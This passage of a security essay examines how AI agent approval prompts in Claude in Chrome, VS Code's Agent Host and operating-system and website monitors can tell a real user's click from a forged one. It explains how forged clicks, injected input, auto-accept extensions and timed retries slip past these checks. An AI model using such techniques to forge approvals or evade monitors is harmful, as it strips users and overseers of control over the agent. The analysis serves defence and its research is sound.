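In August 2026 Anthropic took the extension out of beta and released it as Claude in Chrome on every paid plan. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* doesn't mention the forged click, so it is unclear whether the company has fixed the flaw. The announcement does describe a change to the approval step that Manifold's lower score depended on. Claude now automatically approves actions it judges safe, unless the user turns this off. A separate program, called a classifier, compares each proposed action with the user's original request and blocks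 those that don't match.

Anthropic tested these defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants hostile instructions in material that an agent reads. In its current evaluation, 3.8 per cent of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded without the added safeguards. With the classifier and a screening system for web content, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3 per cent succeeded against Claude Fable 5.

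These results are encouraging for planted text, but they don't measure what happens when an attacker forges the user's request. Suppose a scripted click starts the Gmail task and the extension records it as the user's request. When Claude then opens Gmail, the action matches the recorded request, so the classifier has no mismatch to block. It might still block a later step that the task didn't include, such as forwarding the mail to a stranger. The classifier's protection therefore depends on the extension correctly identifying who made the request.

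If the click handler is unchanged, the 7.7 score may now be too low for a user who keeps the new default, since the score is based on her having to approve the task herself. She can restore manual approval in the settings. She can also remove any extension she doesn't need that has permission to read or change data on claude.ai, since such an extension could forge the click.

### Google's rule for extensions

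Google has tried to keep such extensions out of its store. In *Chrome Web Store policy updates* (2026), Walton announced a ban on extensions made to get around the safeguards or usage limits of AI services. Google published the rule on 1 July and said it would enforce it from 1 August.

Playtech described the rule as a ban on extensions that manipulate AI assistants, which is broader than Google's wording. Android Authority thought it was aimed at tools that bypass limits set by AI companies, which a user may have installed for that purpose. Whether the rule covers Manifold's attack is debatable. The forged click starts a task from Anthropic's own list and, in the default mode, leaves the approval box in place, so a rogue extension's developer could claim to have circumvented nothing. Google could remove the extension anyway, because its *Program Policies* already prohibited spyware and malicious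 scripts.

A store rule also depends on Google recognising the extension's purpose. LayerX thought that an extension with no special permissions would probably pass review. Until Google finds and removes such an extension, the user's protection depends on what Claude's extension will accept from the page.

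## Approval prompts in VS Code and related editors

The rogue extension in Manifold's demonstration needed Claude because it could not open the user's mail itself. An extension in a code editor has much wider access and can often read a file or send it somewhere without an agent's help. The approval prompt in VS Code therefore limits the agent but does little to limit other extensions.

Suppose the agent preparing the tax return runs in VS Code and proposes a terminal command that would upload the bank statements. The editor may show a prompt with an Allow button or run the command without prompting, depending on the user's earlier choices.

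### What an extension can already do

The window that shows the prompt is a renderer. Pasero explains that since the move to sandboxing, it can't use Node.js, which gives JavaScript programs access to files and other programs. To save a file, the window has to send a message to another process.

According to VS Code's *Extension runtime security*, the extension host has the same permissions as the editor, so an extension can read and write the user's files, make network requests, run other programs and change a project's settings. Each window has one extension host for all its extensions, so a spell checker may share a process with an agent.

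*UntrustIDE*, a paper by Lin, Koishybayev and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024, states that extensions have full access to view and modify the interface. This contradicts Microsoft's claim that the extension host keeps them from changing it. Microsoft's documentation lists the restriction under "Stability and Performance", which suggests that Microsoft had badly written extensions in mind rather than hostile ones. A hostile extension that can write files and start programs has other ways to affect the window, including injecting input through the operating system, so a defender should assume that it can reach the prompt.

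To keep hostile extensions out of its Marketplace, Microsoft scans each new version with several antivirus engines and runs it in an isolated test machine. It can also remove a malicious extension from users' computers. Since version 1.97, VS Code has asked users to confirm that they trust a publisher the first time they install one of its extensions. Their answer also covers the publishers of any other extensions that the installed one depends on.

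An extension that can upload the bank statements itself gains little by forging an approval, but it might do so to hide its part, since the log would show a command from the agent with the user's apparent consent. It might also do so because the agent runs on a remote machine that the extension can't reach. The most common reason is probably harmless, which is that the user is tired of pressing Allow.

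### What a command handler learns

Much of VS Code works through commands, which are named actions that a menu, a keyboard shortcut or an extension can trigger. A developer registers a handler for each command. If an agent extension has a command for approving its next action, the handler must accept or reject the call, much as Claude's script on claude.ai had to accept or reject a click.

It has less information to go on. VS Code's *Commands* explains that the same handler runs whichever way the command starts, and that only the arguments, the values the editor passes to it, differ:

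| How the command starts | What the handler receives |
|---|---|
| Another extension's code | Whatever values that extension supplies |
| A link in the editor's text | The values written into the link |
| The Command Palette, a searchable list of commands | Nothing, for a command that an extension added |
| A keyboard shortcut | One value, if the shortcut's definition includes it |
| A menu | Context such as the selected file |

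None of these values identifies the caller. Another extension can call the handler with no arguments, as the command palette does, or with the file that a menu would have passed. The handler can't reliably tell whether the call came from a person, a shortcut or another extension, whereas a click handler in a web page can at least check isTrusted.

VS Code also has an isTrusted property, which an extension sets on formatted text to let links in that text run commands. It means something different from the browser property of the same name. The documentation warns developers to clean the text first, so that only expected commands can run. Otherwise a user might physically click a link whose wording and command both came from an attacker.

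A developer can also set a condition that disables a command. The documentation mentions this for menus and keyboard shortcuts, so it can't be relied on to stop another extension from calling the command.

An extension can operate the editor's own Allow button through a command if the editor's developers registered one for it. They have good reason to, since people who work without a mouse need a keyboard shortcut for the button.

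### Approvals sent to the Agent Host

Microsoft introduced the Agent Host process as an opt-in feature in version 1.129, in July 2026, and had enabled it in the standard release by late August. In *Introducing the Agent Host for persistent, portable agent sessions*, Lourens, Peet and Murtaugh (2026) give two practical reasons for the change: an agent in the extension host stopped working when the user closed its window, and every window loaded its own copy of the agent software.

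Editor windows now connect to the Agent Host as clients, using an open set of rules called the Agent Host Protocol. Other developers can write clients too, and Microsoft offers libraries for several programming languages. Lourens and colleagues list approving tool calls among the things a client can do. (A tool call is an agent's request to use a function, such as the terminal.)

In the May 2026 version of Microsoft's *Actions Reference*, an approval is a short message that includes the client's yes and a field for how the tool was confirmed. It can also include the option the client selected and any changes the client made to the command before approving it. The message's envelope has a place for the client's identifier. There is no field for a mouse event, a key press or an isTrusted value.

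The host's log can therefore show which client approved the upload, but the client supplies the reason. If the client records that the user confirmed the command, the host has no input data to check that against. The agent receives even less information than the host. Microsoft's *Architecture* describes the answer to an agent's permission request as a request number and a yes or no. This makes the host's record a better source than the agent's for a monitor checking who approved an action.

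Under the protocol, the host should check who sent a tool's result and reject it if it came from any client other than the one running the tool. The reference lists no equivalent check for approvals. This suits sessions shared between several computers, but it may also let a program that can connect as a client give approval.

A host that the user starts separately accepts only local connections by default and requires a connection token, a secret that the client must present. The token should keep out an ordinary web page, but it offers less protection against a program running under the user's account, which may be able to obtain the token.

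Mitch Ashley, an analyst at The Futurum Group, told *DevOps.com* that audit trails now have to distinguish people who observed a session from those who acted on it (*VS Code 1.129 moves agent sessions out of the editor window*). The client identifier helps, but it identifies the program, not the person using it.

Help Net Security's *VS Code agent host runs Copilot, Claude, and Codex* reports that an agent can read another session's recent conversation and send it a message to steer the work. VS Code asks for confirmation before sending the message and limits how many an agent can send in a burst. Here, too, it matters whether a real user approved the message, because a message from one agent can set off a series of actions by another.

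### How approvals work now

The user chooses a permission level for each session. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes three levels for sessions with GitHub's Copilot agent: Manual, Assisted and Allow all. These names are recent, as GitHub (2026) listed Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot in its notes on the March 2026 releases. Claude and OpenAI's Codex have their own modes in the editor, and one Codex mode sends approval requests to an automatic reviewer.

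Under **Manual permissions**, the default, common read-only commands run automatically, while risky ones such as rm, which deletes files, need approval. Users can add their own rules. A rule set to "false" requires approval for a command but doesn't block it. VS Code automatically approves a line containing several commands only if every part matches a "true" rule and none matches a "false" one.

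Microsoft calls these terminal rules "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". The editor can misread commands written for some shells, and someone can disguise a command so it doesn't match a rule. Copilot may also approve a read-only or sandboxed command before it checks the rules, so a user who has required approval for that command might never see a prompt.

When a prompt appears, "Allow Once" is the default choice for commands, web requests and file access. The user can instead save the approval for the session or permanently. For a command such as `npm run build`, the user can approve either that exact command or every command that begins with it. A saved approval for a website covers only the host shown, not its subdomains, but a saved approval for a folder can cover a whole project. Reading and editing files require separate approvals.

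On the user's own machine, VS Code keeps saved approvals for commands and websites in sync with her settings. It doesn't copy a project's settings to the Agent Host, which should stop a downloaded project from bringing its own approvals. But an installed extension that can write to the user's settings file, typically in her home directory, could in principle add an approval rule without forging a click.

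**Assisted permissions** sends each tool call to a language model that judges its risk. The model approves actions it classes as clearly safe, and the rest wait for the user. *Visual Studio Code 1.130* (2026) listed the feature in July. Thomas, on the French site *menow.fr*, reports that GitHub made it generally available on 26 October in VS Code, the Copilot app and Copilot's command-line tool. A company can forbid Allow all while keeping assisted permissions, or turn assisted permissions off separately.

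A November update let users write instructions for the reviewer, such as to always ask before installing packages. According to VS Code's *Visual Studio Code 1.147*, the same update stopped the reviewer from treating requests by automations and other agents as if the user had written them. Otherwise, another agent's message could have counted as evidence of what the user wanted. Claude in Chrome's classifier faces the same difficulty. The reviewer now also considers the user's answers to an agent's questions, so a refusal can block something an earlier answer approved.

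**Allow all** runs every tool call without confirmation. Sessions in the separate Agents window that work in a worktree (a second copy of the project's files) always use this level. Autopilot approves everything too, but it also retries after errors and answers questions that would otherwise hold up the work.

Techzine reported in June 2026 that version 1.124 enabled Autopilot by default for all users. This probably means that everyone could now select it without first turning on a setting. The current documentation still lists Manual as the default level, and VS Code shows a warning the first time a user selects Autopilot or Allow all. But the Agents window saves the user's last approval setting and offers it for the next session.

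**Sandboxing** is separate from all these levels. It restricts which files and network addresses a terminal command can reach, even after approval. It may protect the bank statements better than the prompt does, because a sandbox that blocks the outside address stops the upload no matter who pressed Allow. But it covers terminal commands, not every tool, and Microsoft still describes it as a preview on macOS and Linux and as experimental on Windows.

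Hooks are another control that doesn't depend on a click. In its February release notes, GitHub (2026) described them as user code that runs at set points in an agent's work and can block a command before it executes.

### What a click still proves

Under these rules, an agent may work for hours without anyone pressing Allow. The user did something at some point, but that action may have much or little to do with the upload.

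| What let the command run | What the user did |
|---|---|
| A press on "Allow Once" | Answered a prompt for this command |
| A saved approval | Answered a prompt for an earlier command or a group of commands |
| A built-in rule for read-only commands | Nothing beyond leaving the default rules on |
| The Assisted reviewer | Chose the level, then confirmed a warning the first time |
| Allow all or Autopilot | Chose the setting, then confirmed a warning the first time |
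| A worktree session | Started a session of that kind |
| An extension that accepts prompts | Installed the extension and left it running |

Only the first row includes a gesture that concerns this particular upload. In the others, the user made a decision about a class of actions, sometimes weeks earlier. That decision may be valid. A programmer who allows all test commands has authorised the next test run, and asking her again would add nothing. But a monitor can't treat such a decision as proof that the user has seen the bank-statement command.

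If the editor approves routine actions automatically, the remaining prompts are for commands that a rule or a model flagged as doubtful, so it matters more whether a person answered them. Users may also pay more attention to each prompt when they see fewer of them, though this varies, and the prompt still has to describe the action accurately.

Changing the permission level deserves more protection than any single approval, because a forged switch to Allow all lets every later command through, while a forged press on Allow lets through only one. Agent Client Protocol's *Tool calls*, part of a separate standard for connecting editors and agents, says agents should not switch to a mode that reduces oversight "without user action". This is a good rule, but an editor can enforce it only if it can recognise a user's action.

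### Extensions that press Allow

Some users install an extension to answer approval prompts for them. In *Now..Auto-Accept works inside Agent Manager....(50k+ downloads)*, Baker claimed that his extension for Google's Antigravity editor had more than 54,000 downloads and thousands of daily users about a month after its release. These are his own figures, from a post advertising a paid feature, and the number of downloads may exceed the number of users. He charged nine dollars a month for automatic acceptance in Antigravity's Agent Manager window, so he evidently expected some users to pay to avoid the prompts.

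A monitor should not classify an extension's automatic approvals as an attack when the user chose the extension for that purpose, because in that sense she authorised the scripted input. But if the extension operates the same control that a person would, the editor may log each step as a user's approval. The log could then contain 300 approvals from a period when the user was away from the computer, which could mislead an investigator about what she reviewed.

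As a result, a company might blame an employee for approving a harmful command she never saw. An attacker's extension might also press Allow among hundreds of automatic approvals, where one more would be hard to notice.

The editor's own Allow all mode has about the same effect on safety as an outside extension that approves prompts automatically, but the editor can log that it skipped the prompt. In the Agent Host Protocol, for example, the field that records how a tool call was confirmed can show that no confirmation was needed. An outside extension leaves no such record unless its developer adds one. A company that wants accurate logs may therefore do better to permit a built-in automatic mode, with sandboxing, than to ban it and have its programmers install something else.

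A monitor can still look for signs of automation by checking the list of installed extensions. It can also compare the time of each approval with recent keyboard and mouse activity, as some operating-system monitors do. A run of approvals that each follow the prompt within a few milliseconds is unlikely to come from a person.

### Untrusted input that reaches extensions

An honest developer's mistake can make an extension dangerous. Lin and colleagues assumed that developers were honest and looked for mistakes that would let an outsider take control of the extensions.

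The researchers collected 43,436 extensions from Microsoft's Marketplace in January 2023, of which 25,402 contained code. They used taint analysis, which traces whether data from an untrusted source can reach a sensitive operation. The untrusted sources were a project's settings, files, network responses, and messages to small web servers that some extensions run on the user's machine. The sensitive operations were running a shell command, treating text as code, and writing a file. This gave them 12 searches, one for each pair of source and operation.

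The team confirmed working attacks on 21 extensions with over six million installations in total. One of them, git-graph, which draws a project's history, had 5.1 million. Git-graph took the location of a program from the project's own settings and ran whatever it found there, so an attacker could run a script on a user's machine by getting the user to open a project the attacker had prepared.

The count of 21 is a minimum. The researchers found 389 extensions in which a project's settings could reach a shell command, but manually examined only the 27 with the most installations. They confirmed attacks on seven of these and ruled out five. Some of the others had unreadable code or were no longer available.

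They also assumed that the user had left Restricted Mode, which limits what VS Code extensions can do in an unfamiliar project. She leaves it by pressing a button to confirm that she trusts the project's authors. This real gesture shows that she wanted to use the project, but it hardly shows that she meant to run an attacker's script.

Some of the flaws resemble ClaudeBleed. Lin and colleagues describe a 2021 case in which the security company Snyk found that LaTeX Workshop, an extension for writing documents, accepted messages from any website open in the user's browser. A site could use the extension to start a program on the user's computer.

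The data come from early 2023, before most programmers had agents in their editors, and many of these extensions will have changed. The finding still matters for approval prompts because an attacker who takes over a legitimate extension gains all its access to files and programs. The Marketplace's checks on publishers offer little protection against this, since the publisher did nothing malicious.

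### Browser and editor compared

The two kinds of program share much of their code, but they give extensions very different amounts of freedom.

| | Browser | VS Code and editors built on it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation between extensions | The browser limits each extension to its own permissions | A window's extensions share one host process, which has the editor's permissions |
| Mark on scripted input | isTrusted is false for clicks made by page script; input sent through the browser's pipeline has no standard mark | Command handlers don't learn who called them; an approval message has a reason field that the client fills in |
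| Who can reach the prompt | For a prompt in a page, the page's scripts and extensions with access to that site; for one in an extension's side panel, far fewer | The window that draws it and any client connected to the session; extensions may reach it through commands, settings or injected input |
| Access to files and shell | Extensions have no general access | Extensions can read and write files and run programs |
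| What an outside monitor sees | The browser acting, whether the user or an agent clicked | The editor or Agent Host starting a program, perhaps after an approval from another machine |

Editor extensions have access to files and programs because tasks such as compiling code and running tests require starting other programs. A strict browser-style sandbox would break extensions that do this work. The web version of VS Code does confine some extensions to the browser. Microsoft could offer similar confinement on the desktop for extensions that don't need more access, but the tools programmers rely on most would probably still need full access.

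Microsoft also designed the Agent Host to accept approvals from several devices. It could limit this, for example by letting the user choose which clients may approve risky actions.

The lack of caller identity in command handlers is easier to fix. VS Code could pass each handler the source of the call, either its own interface or a specific extension. It could also attach a record of the triggering input event to each approval, including the isTrusted value that the window receives. These changes would expose ordinary auto-accept extensions and make logs more accurate. They would not stop a hostile extension that injects clicks through the operating system, because those clicks are also trusted events.

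The two columns are also becoming harder to separate. A preview feature in VS Code 1.147 lets an agent in the editor control the user's Chrome or Edge browser, with existing logins, through a companion extension. A website then receives a click from the browser, but the record of who approved it may be in the editor. An investigator would need both logs and a way to match an approval in one with a click in the other.

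## Operating-system monitors that tie actions to recent input

Browsers and editors keep separate records of a click, but both receive the click from the operating system, which also controls much of what a program may do next, such as turning on the camera or opening a network connection. A monitor in the operating system can therefore allow a sensitive action only if a physical device produced input shortly before, and block actions a program attempts while nobody is touching the computer.

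In the bank statement case, the monitor would check whether a mouse button went down just before the upload, so it would not have to rely on the browser's record that something pressed Allow. Researchers have built such monitors since 2005, mostly to catch spyware.

### Connections that no user started

Cui, Katz and Tan (2005), in *BINDER*, designed a detector for worms and spyware on personal computers. They observed that most network traffic on such a computer follows something the user did, while malicious programs tend to run in the background and receive no input. BINDER records keystrokes and clicks, the start and end of each process, and network activity. When a process requests an outgoing connection, BINDER measures up to three delays:

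- the time since the process last received user input or incoming data
- the time between the last input or data its parent process received and the start of the new process
- the time since the process last contacted the same host

The connection counts as normal if any of these delays is below its limit. The first two delays are usually a few seconds and the third a few minutes. BINDER also accepts connections on a list of exceptions, such as software updates, and adds to its rules after false alarms. It reports any other connection as a sign of a break-in.

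BINDER tracks processes because timing alone is easy to beat. A malicious program could watch for a keystroke and send its data immediately afterwards. Under BINDER's rules, that keystroke helps only if it went to the malicious program or the program that started it.

BINDER makes an exception for web browsers by letting input to any process justify a browser's connection, because clicking a link in an email may open the page in a browser that is already running. This exception would make BINDER a poor monitor for an agent in a browser. The model's replies arrive as network data, and the upload of the bank statements would follow within seconds, so BINDER would probably class the upload as normal.

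In preliminary tests, Cui and colleagues kept false alarms to about one a week and detected real email worms and spyware. They acknowledged that a program could fake user input through system functions and proposed monitoring those functions.

### Giving the button a known meaning

BINDER can establish that the user did something, but not what she wanted. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) addresses this with access control gadgets, which are controls that the system supplies for each resource, such as a button for the camera. An application places the button in its own window, and when the user presses it, the system gives that application access to the camera. The button has only one meaning, so the monitor doesn't have to guess from timing what the user wanted.

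The disadvantage is that developers have to rewrite their applications to use the gadgets. Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda (2016) accepted in *Overhaul* that this design is more secure than their own, but they wanted one that would work with existing Linux programs.

They also describe Gyrus, a 2014 system that matches content instead of timing. Gyrus uses virtualisation, which runs software inside a simulated computer, to isolate its display from the application. It shows the user the text in the application's editable fields and guarantees that the application sends that same text over the network. This could catch an agent that displays one address and sends the bank statements to another. It would help less if the agent had written the wrong address in the field, because the user would have to notice the mistake.

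### Overhaul's two-second rule

Overhaul protects the camera, microphone, clipboard and screen contents. Onarlioglu and colleagues modified the Linux kernel and the X server, the program that draws windows and delivers input on many Linux desktops. A request for the microphone goes through four steps:

1. The X server receives a click and checks that a hardware device produced it.
2. It tells the kernel which process will receive the click, and at what time, *t*.
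3. The process asks for the microphone at time *t* + *n*.
4. The kernel allows the request if *n* is below a set limit, and an alert appears on the screen.

Overhaul's alerts all include a picture chosen by the user, so other programs can't easily fake them. Overhaul also ignores clicks on a window that has only just appeared, because a malicious program might have put the window under the pointer to catch a click meant for something else.

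The researchers found that a limit below one second could block legitimate requests, while two seconds was enough. They tested 58 applications that use the camera, microphone or screen. The only questionable alert came from Skype, which tried to use the camera as soon as it started. The delayed-screenshot feature in some tools stopped working because the permission expired before the delay ended. Overhaul can't support scheduled tasks for the same reason.

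In a study of 46 computer science students, all of them found a Skype call under Overhaul the same as usual. During a second task, a hidden program tried to use the camera, and Overhaul blocked it and displayed an alert. Twenty-four students stopped to report the alert, 16 noticed it but mentioned it only when asked, and 6 noticed nothing.

One of the researchers also ran home-made spyware on two personal computers for 21 days. The spyware collected passwords, emails and pictures of a bank account on the unprotected machine, but nothing on the one running Overhaul, which blocked no legitimate program. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one volunteer and one piece of spyware that didn't try to evade the monitor.

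### What the window lets through by chance

Suppose a user clicks at random, independent moments, 12 times a minute on average, and each click opens a 2-second window. An unrelated action gets through if at least one click occurred in the 2 seconds before it. The average number of clicks in 2 seconds is 12 × 2/60 = 0.4, so the probability of no clicks is e^(−0.4), or about 67%. The unrelated action therefore gets through about 33% of the time.

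A shorter window reduces this probability but makes the monitor refuse more of the user's own actions, because some programs take a while to respond to a click. For illustration, the last column below assumes that the delay between a click and the resulting action averages half a second and follows an exponential distribution, in which most delays are short and a few are long. It does not account for late actions that are allowed because of another click.

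| Window | Unrelated actions allowed | Real actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 s | 3% | 74% |
| 0.5 s | 10% | 37% |
| 1 s | 18% | 14% |
| 2 s | 33% | 2% |
| 5 s | 63% | Less than 0.01% |

Shortening the window from two seconds to one nearly halves the number of unrelated actions that get through, but it also blocks about seven times as many real ones. A program that can retry is much more likely to succeed than the table suggests. With a 2-second window, five well-spaced attempts give it an 86% chance of at least one success. Real clicks come in bursts, so the risk is higher while the user is busy and zero while she is away.

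Under Overhaul, the 33% applies when the unrelated action comes from the process that the user clicked on. It doesn't apply to separate spyware, because the kernel records which process received each click and the spyware received none.

*AWare* (Petracca, Reineh and colleagues, 2017) argues that under input-driven access control, a malicious application can steal an input event meant for another by submitting its request first. Overhaul prevents the simplest form of this theft by recording when each process last received input. Whenever one process starts another or sends it a message, Overhaul copies the time of the first process's last input to the second. This allows video calls to work in a browser where one process receives the click and another opens the camera. However, it also allows a malicious program to benefit from a click if it can get the program that received the click to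 send it a message.

### EnTrust and the chain of programs

*Regulating Access to System Sensors in Cooperating Programs* (Petracca, Grossklags and colleagues, 2018) proposed EnTrust, an Android monitor that tracks these chains. *EnTrust* (Petracca, Sun and colleagues, 2019) presented a revised version with a larger experiment.

Suppose a user asks a voice assistant to take a selfie. The assistant passes the request to a camera app, which takes the picture but also records sound and the phone's location. Ordinary Android might allow this, because the user gave the app those permissions when she first used it. EnTrust would treat the recording as a new action resulting from her selfie request.

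It records three kinds of event, each with its time:

- **an input event:** what the user pressed or said, in what context, and which program received it
- **a handoff:** which program passed the request on, and to which other program
- **a sensor request:** which program wants to use which sensor, and for what

EnTrust connects these records into a graph. When a program requests access to a sensor, EnTrust traces the graph back to the input event. The resulting delegation path might run from "take a selfie" through Google Assistant and the camera app to the microphone.

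This works only if there is a single path to trace. If the camera app has just received requests from two programs, EnTrust can't determine which one led to the recording. So it holds back the second request until the app has handled the first or 150 milliseconds have passed. It delays user input in the same way.

The researchers chose that limit from measurements on phones in everyday use. Two different inputs to the same program were always at least 211 milliseconds apart, and programs responded within 22 milliseconds. For handoffs, the shortest gap was 171 milliseconds and the longest response time was 15. In a stress test with 15,000 generated inputs, EnTrust delayed about 1% of all events, by at most 9 milliseconds.

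EnTrust prompts the user for permission the first time a path occurs. The prompt names the user's command, every program in the chain, and the operation the last program requests. If the user agrees, EnTrust saves the answer and applies it whenever the same input leads to exactly the same path. If that input later leads to a different path, EnTrust discards the saved answer and prompts the user again.

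#### What the experiments found

For the 2019 laboratory study, Petracca and colleagues divided 60 people into four groups of 15. Two groups used ordinary Android, which asks for a permission on first use, and two used EnTrust. In each pair, the researchers warned one group that attacks on the phone's sensors were possible. The participants practised with the phones, then did three tasks, each of which included an attack. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

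| Attack | Android, no warning | EnTrust, no warning | Android, warned | EnTrust, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant captures the screen while creating a note | 87% | 20% | 53% | 0% |
| A camera app records sound and location while taking a selfie | 80% | 13% | 47% | 0% |
| A camera app photographs a cheque meant for the bank's app | 67% | 7% | 53% | 0% |

Much of the difference came from whether the phone showed a permission prompt. Many participants using ordinary Android had already granted the permission during practice, so the attack went ahead without a prompt. As a result, even the warned participants did badly, although they refused every malicious request they saw.

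The wording of the prompts seems to have helped too. Across the three tasks, unwarned Android users allowed the malicious access in 9 of the 19 prompts they saw for it, while unwarned EnTrust users allowed it in 6 of 45. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people decide better when a prompt shows which request led to the access.

The 2018 version reported similar results from a study of 44 people. Without a warning, attacks succeeded 73 to 81% of the time under ordinary Android and 9 to 27% under EnTrust.

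EnTrust added few prompts when nine people used it for a week on loaned phones. Ten popular apps needed no more approvals than under ordinary Android, while five voice assistants each needed three or four instead of one. All the prompts came within the first three days, and after that EnTrust relied on saved answers.

Petracca and colleagues acknowledged that a mistaken answer persists once EnTrust has saved it, though users can review past decisions. The malicious programs in the laboratory were also unfamiliar to the participants, who might have been less suspicious of an app they had used for years. Nobody refused a legitimate request, but the study didn't include harmless requests that looked odd.

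### What current systems reveal about input

These monitors depend on a way to tell whether a device produced the input. On Linux, Onarlioglu and colleagues found that the X server marked synthetic events from one of its functions but not those from another, which developers use for testing. They had to change the server to label each event with the driver or extension that generated it.

Wayland, which is replacing X on Linux desktops, gives ordinary programs no standard way to send input directly to each other's windows. They have to go through the compositor, the program that draws the windows and distributes input. The compositor can label the emulated input or ask the user first. But a virtual keyboard made with uinput, the kernel feature described earlier, enters below the compositor and looks like a physical keyboard.

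Windows labels individual events, while macOS asks the user to decide in advance which applications may control others.

| Signal | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Windows: injected flag | Software inserted this mouse event | Whether the user wanted the software to do so |
| Windows: lower-integrity flag | The software had a lower rank of trust | Anything about injection by programs of equal rank, which includes most of the user's applications |
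| Windows: "hardware" origin | The input came from a device or a program with the UIAccess attribute | Which of the two it was |
| macOS: Accessibility permission | The user has let this application control others | Whether the application produced a particular press |
| Wayland: request to the compositor | A program asked to emulate input | Whether an apparent device is a virtual one |

None of these signals identifies the button or tab that the user had in mind.

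The macOS Accessibility permission can be broader than it appears. A guide by the website Starry Hope describes agent-desktop, a free tool from Vercel Labs that lets a coding agent such as Claude Code operate applications on a Mac. The user gives the permission to the terminal application in which the agent runs, not to the agent. Other programs started from the same terminal may therefore be able to use it too.

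By default, agent-desktop presses buttons through the accessibility interface that macOS provides for screen readers, and the pointer doesn't move. A monitor that checks the origin of mouse clicks would have no click to check, so it would also have to watch the accessibility interface.

In Starry Hope's test, Claude Code used agent-desktop to switch on screen recording for a newly installed app, and macOS then asked for the user's password. Claude Code stopped because its instructions were to stop and report any password request, and agent-desktop couldn't type into the password field anyway. A password request protects changes to system settings, but few users would tolerate entering one for every action an agent proposes.

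### Why browsers and editors defeat the method

Overhaul and EnTrust identify programs, but a browser or editor does many unrelated jobs inside one program. Suppose the user clicks "Next page" in one tab. Under Overhaul's rule for messages, the browser's main process now has a recent input time, and any tab it contacts in the next two seconds inherits that time. A hostile page in another tab could then pass the monitor's camera check because of that unrelated click, although the browser's own camera permission would still apply. Overhaul's tests didn't cover this case. The researchers checked that wanted video calls worked in browsers, and their spyware ran as a separate program.

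Editors have the same problem, because all the extensions in an editor window share one extension host. If the window sends the host a message about each edit, a programmer who types steadily keeps a 2-second period from expiring. Any extension in the host could then upload a file, and the monitor would attribute the upload to her typing.

Agents also break the assumption that actions quickly follow requests. If the user asks for her tax return at 10:00 and the agent tries to upload the statements at 10:20, a 2-second window opened by her request has already closed. A window long enough to cover the delay would be useless, because practically any action would fall inside a window opened by some click. At 12 clicks a minute, she would make about 240 clicks in those 20 minutes. EnTrust's 150-millisecond limit depends even more on quick responses.

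If a developer extended EnTrust from sensors to network connections and removed its time limit, a user's saved approval for downloading a tax form could also let the agent upload her statements. Both actions would follow the same path from her request through the browser to the network, and that path identifies the programs involved but not the file or the address.

Saved answers would also be harder to match to requests made to an agent. In the field study, EnTrust treated "take a selfie" and "take a picture of me" as different commands until the researchers used Google software to group commands by meaning. A request to an agent may be several sentences long and may never recur in the same words. Grouping similar requests would reduce the number of prompts, but it could combine two requests that differ only in who receives the bank statements.

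A monitor could do better by checking the press on Allow instead of the original request. The approval should follow the press almost immediately, so the monitor could use a window of 150 milliseconds without refusing many real approvals. If the user clicks 12 times a minute, an approval forged at a random moment would fall within that window only about 3% of the time. The browser or editor would have to report each approval to the monitor as it happened. A malicious program that can observe the user's input could still wait for her to click something else and forge the approval then.

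The absence of input is stronger evidence than its presence. If an editor records an approval when nobody has touched the keyboard or mouse for ten minutes, the user almost certainly didn't press Allow on that machine. The approval may still be legitimate, since she could have given it from another computer or by voice, but an investigator would know to look at it first.

The monitor can identify which button the user pressed only if the application helps or the monitor controls the button itself. An operating system could draw the Allow button, as Roesner and colleagues proposed for cameras and other resources, and display the file and the address beside it. A press would then have a known meaning, and the system could reject presses that came from software. But unlike a camera button, which always does the same thing, an agent's Allow button could approve almost any action, so the system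 would have to rely on the browser or editor to describe each action accurately.

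## Websites that tell agents from people by behaviour

The operating system can partly check whether a program produced a click, but a website receives only the events that the browser passes on. An agent's click can arrive as a trusted event, like a person's. Many website operators therefore analyse how visitors move the pointer, type and scroll. They do this to stop abuse, such as testing stolen passwords in bulk, and some also want to control or charge for visits by AI companies.

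The monitor guarding the bank statements could use these methods. If the agent's clicks look different from the user's, the monitor might be able to tell which of them clicked Allow.

### What a page can measure

When a person uses a mouse, the pointer follows a continuous, slightly irregular path, and the page receives many movement events. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) recorded seven AI agents, none of which moved the pointer this way. For each click, the page received one movement event at the click location, followed immediately by the press and release, so the pointer seemed to jump from button to button.

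Press duration is the time between pressing a button or key and letting it go. In the recordings used for *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026), people held the mouse button for about 110 milliseconds on average, with considerable variation. The agent tested in the paper finished its clicks in under 2 milliseconds.

The order of key events can also help tell agents from people. People often press the next key before they have released the last one, so the page receives two presses and then two releases. Software that types one character at a time usually releases each key before pressing the next. Some agents also use keyboard shortcuts that don't match the operating system they report. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted text with Ctrl+V instead of the Mac shortcut, Cmd+V.

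Typing rhythm varied a lot between the agents in Wang and colleagues' study. Three of them pasted whole passages. Claude for Chrome filled in fields without pressing any keys, and when the task told it to type, it left less than a millisecond between keys. The other three averaged between 1 and 10 milliseconds. The students typed far more slowly and less regularly. Corrections did not reliably separate agents from students, because two of the agents pressed the delete key about as often as the students did. One of these, Skyvern, repeatedly typed an answer, deleted it and typed another with the same meaning.

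Agents scroll in jumps. Some go straight to an element, probably because they get its location from the page's code, while others move down in short steps and process each view. Most agents scrolled for less time than the students, but ChatGPT Agent scrolled for longer.

An agent also pauses while its model computes the next step, then often acts in a burst. Choudhary and colleagues expected this rhythm to distinguish agents from people and designed four measurements of it, but their detector worked just as well without them. People also pause, to read. The pauses are more useful for identifying the model behind an agent. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) started with visitors already known to be agents and tried to identify which of 14 models was driving each one. Their best result for a single model was 96%, on a score that combines missed cases and false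 matches, and timing contributed most. Performance fell to near chance when they trained the method on agents using one control program and tested it on agents using another. They consider this kind of identification a security risk because a hostile site could choose an attack suited to the model.

### How well the classifiers did

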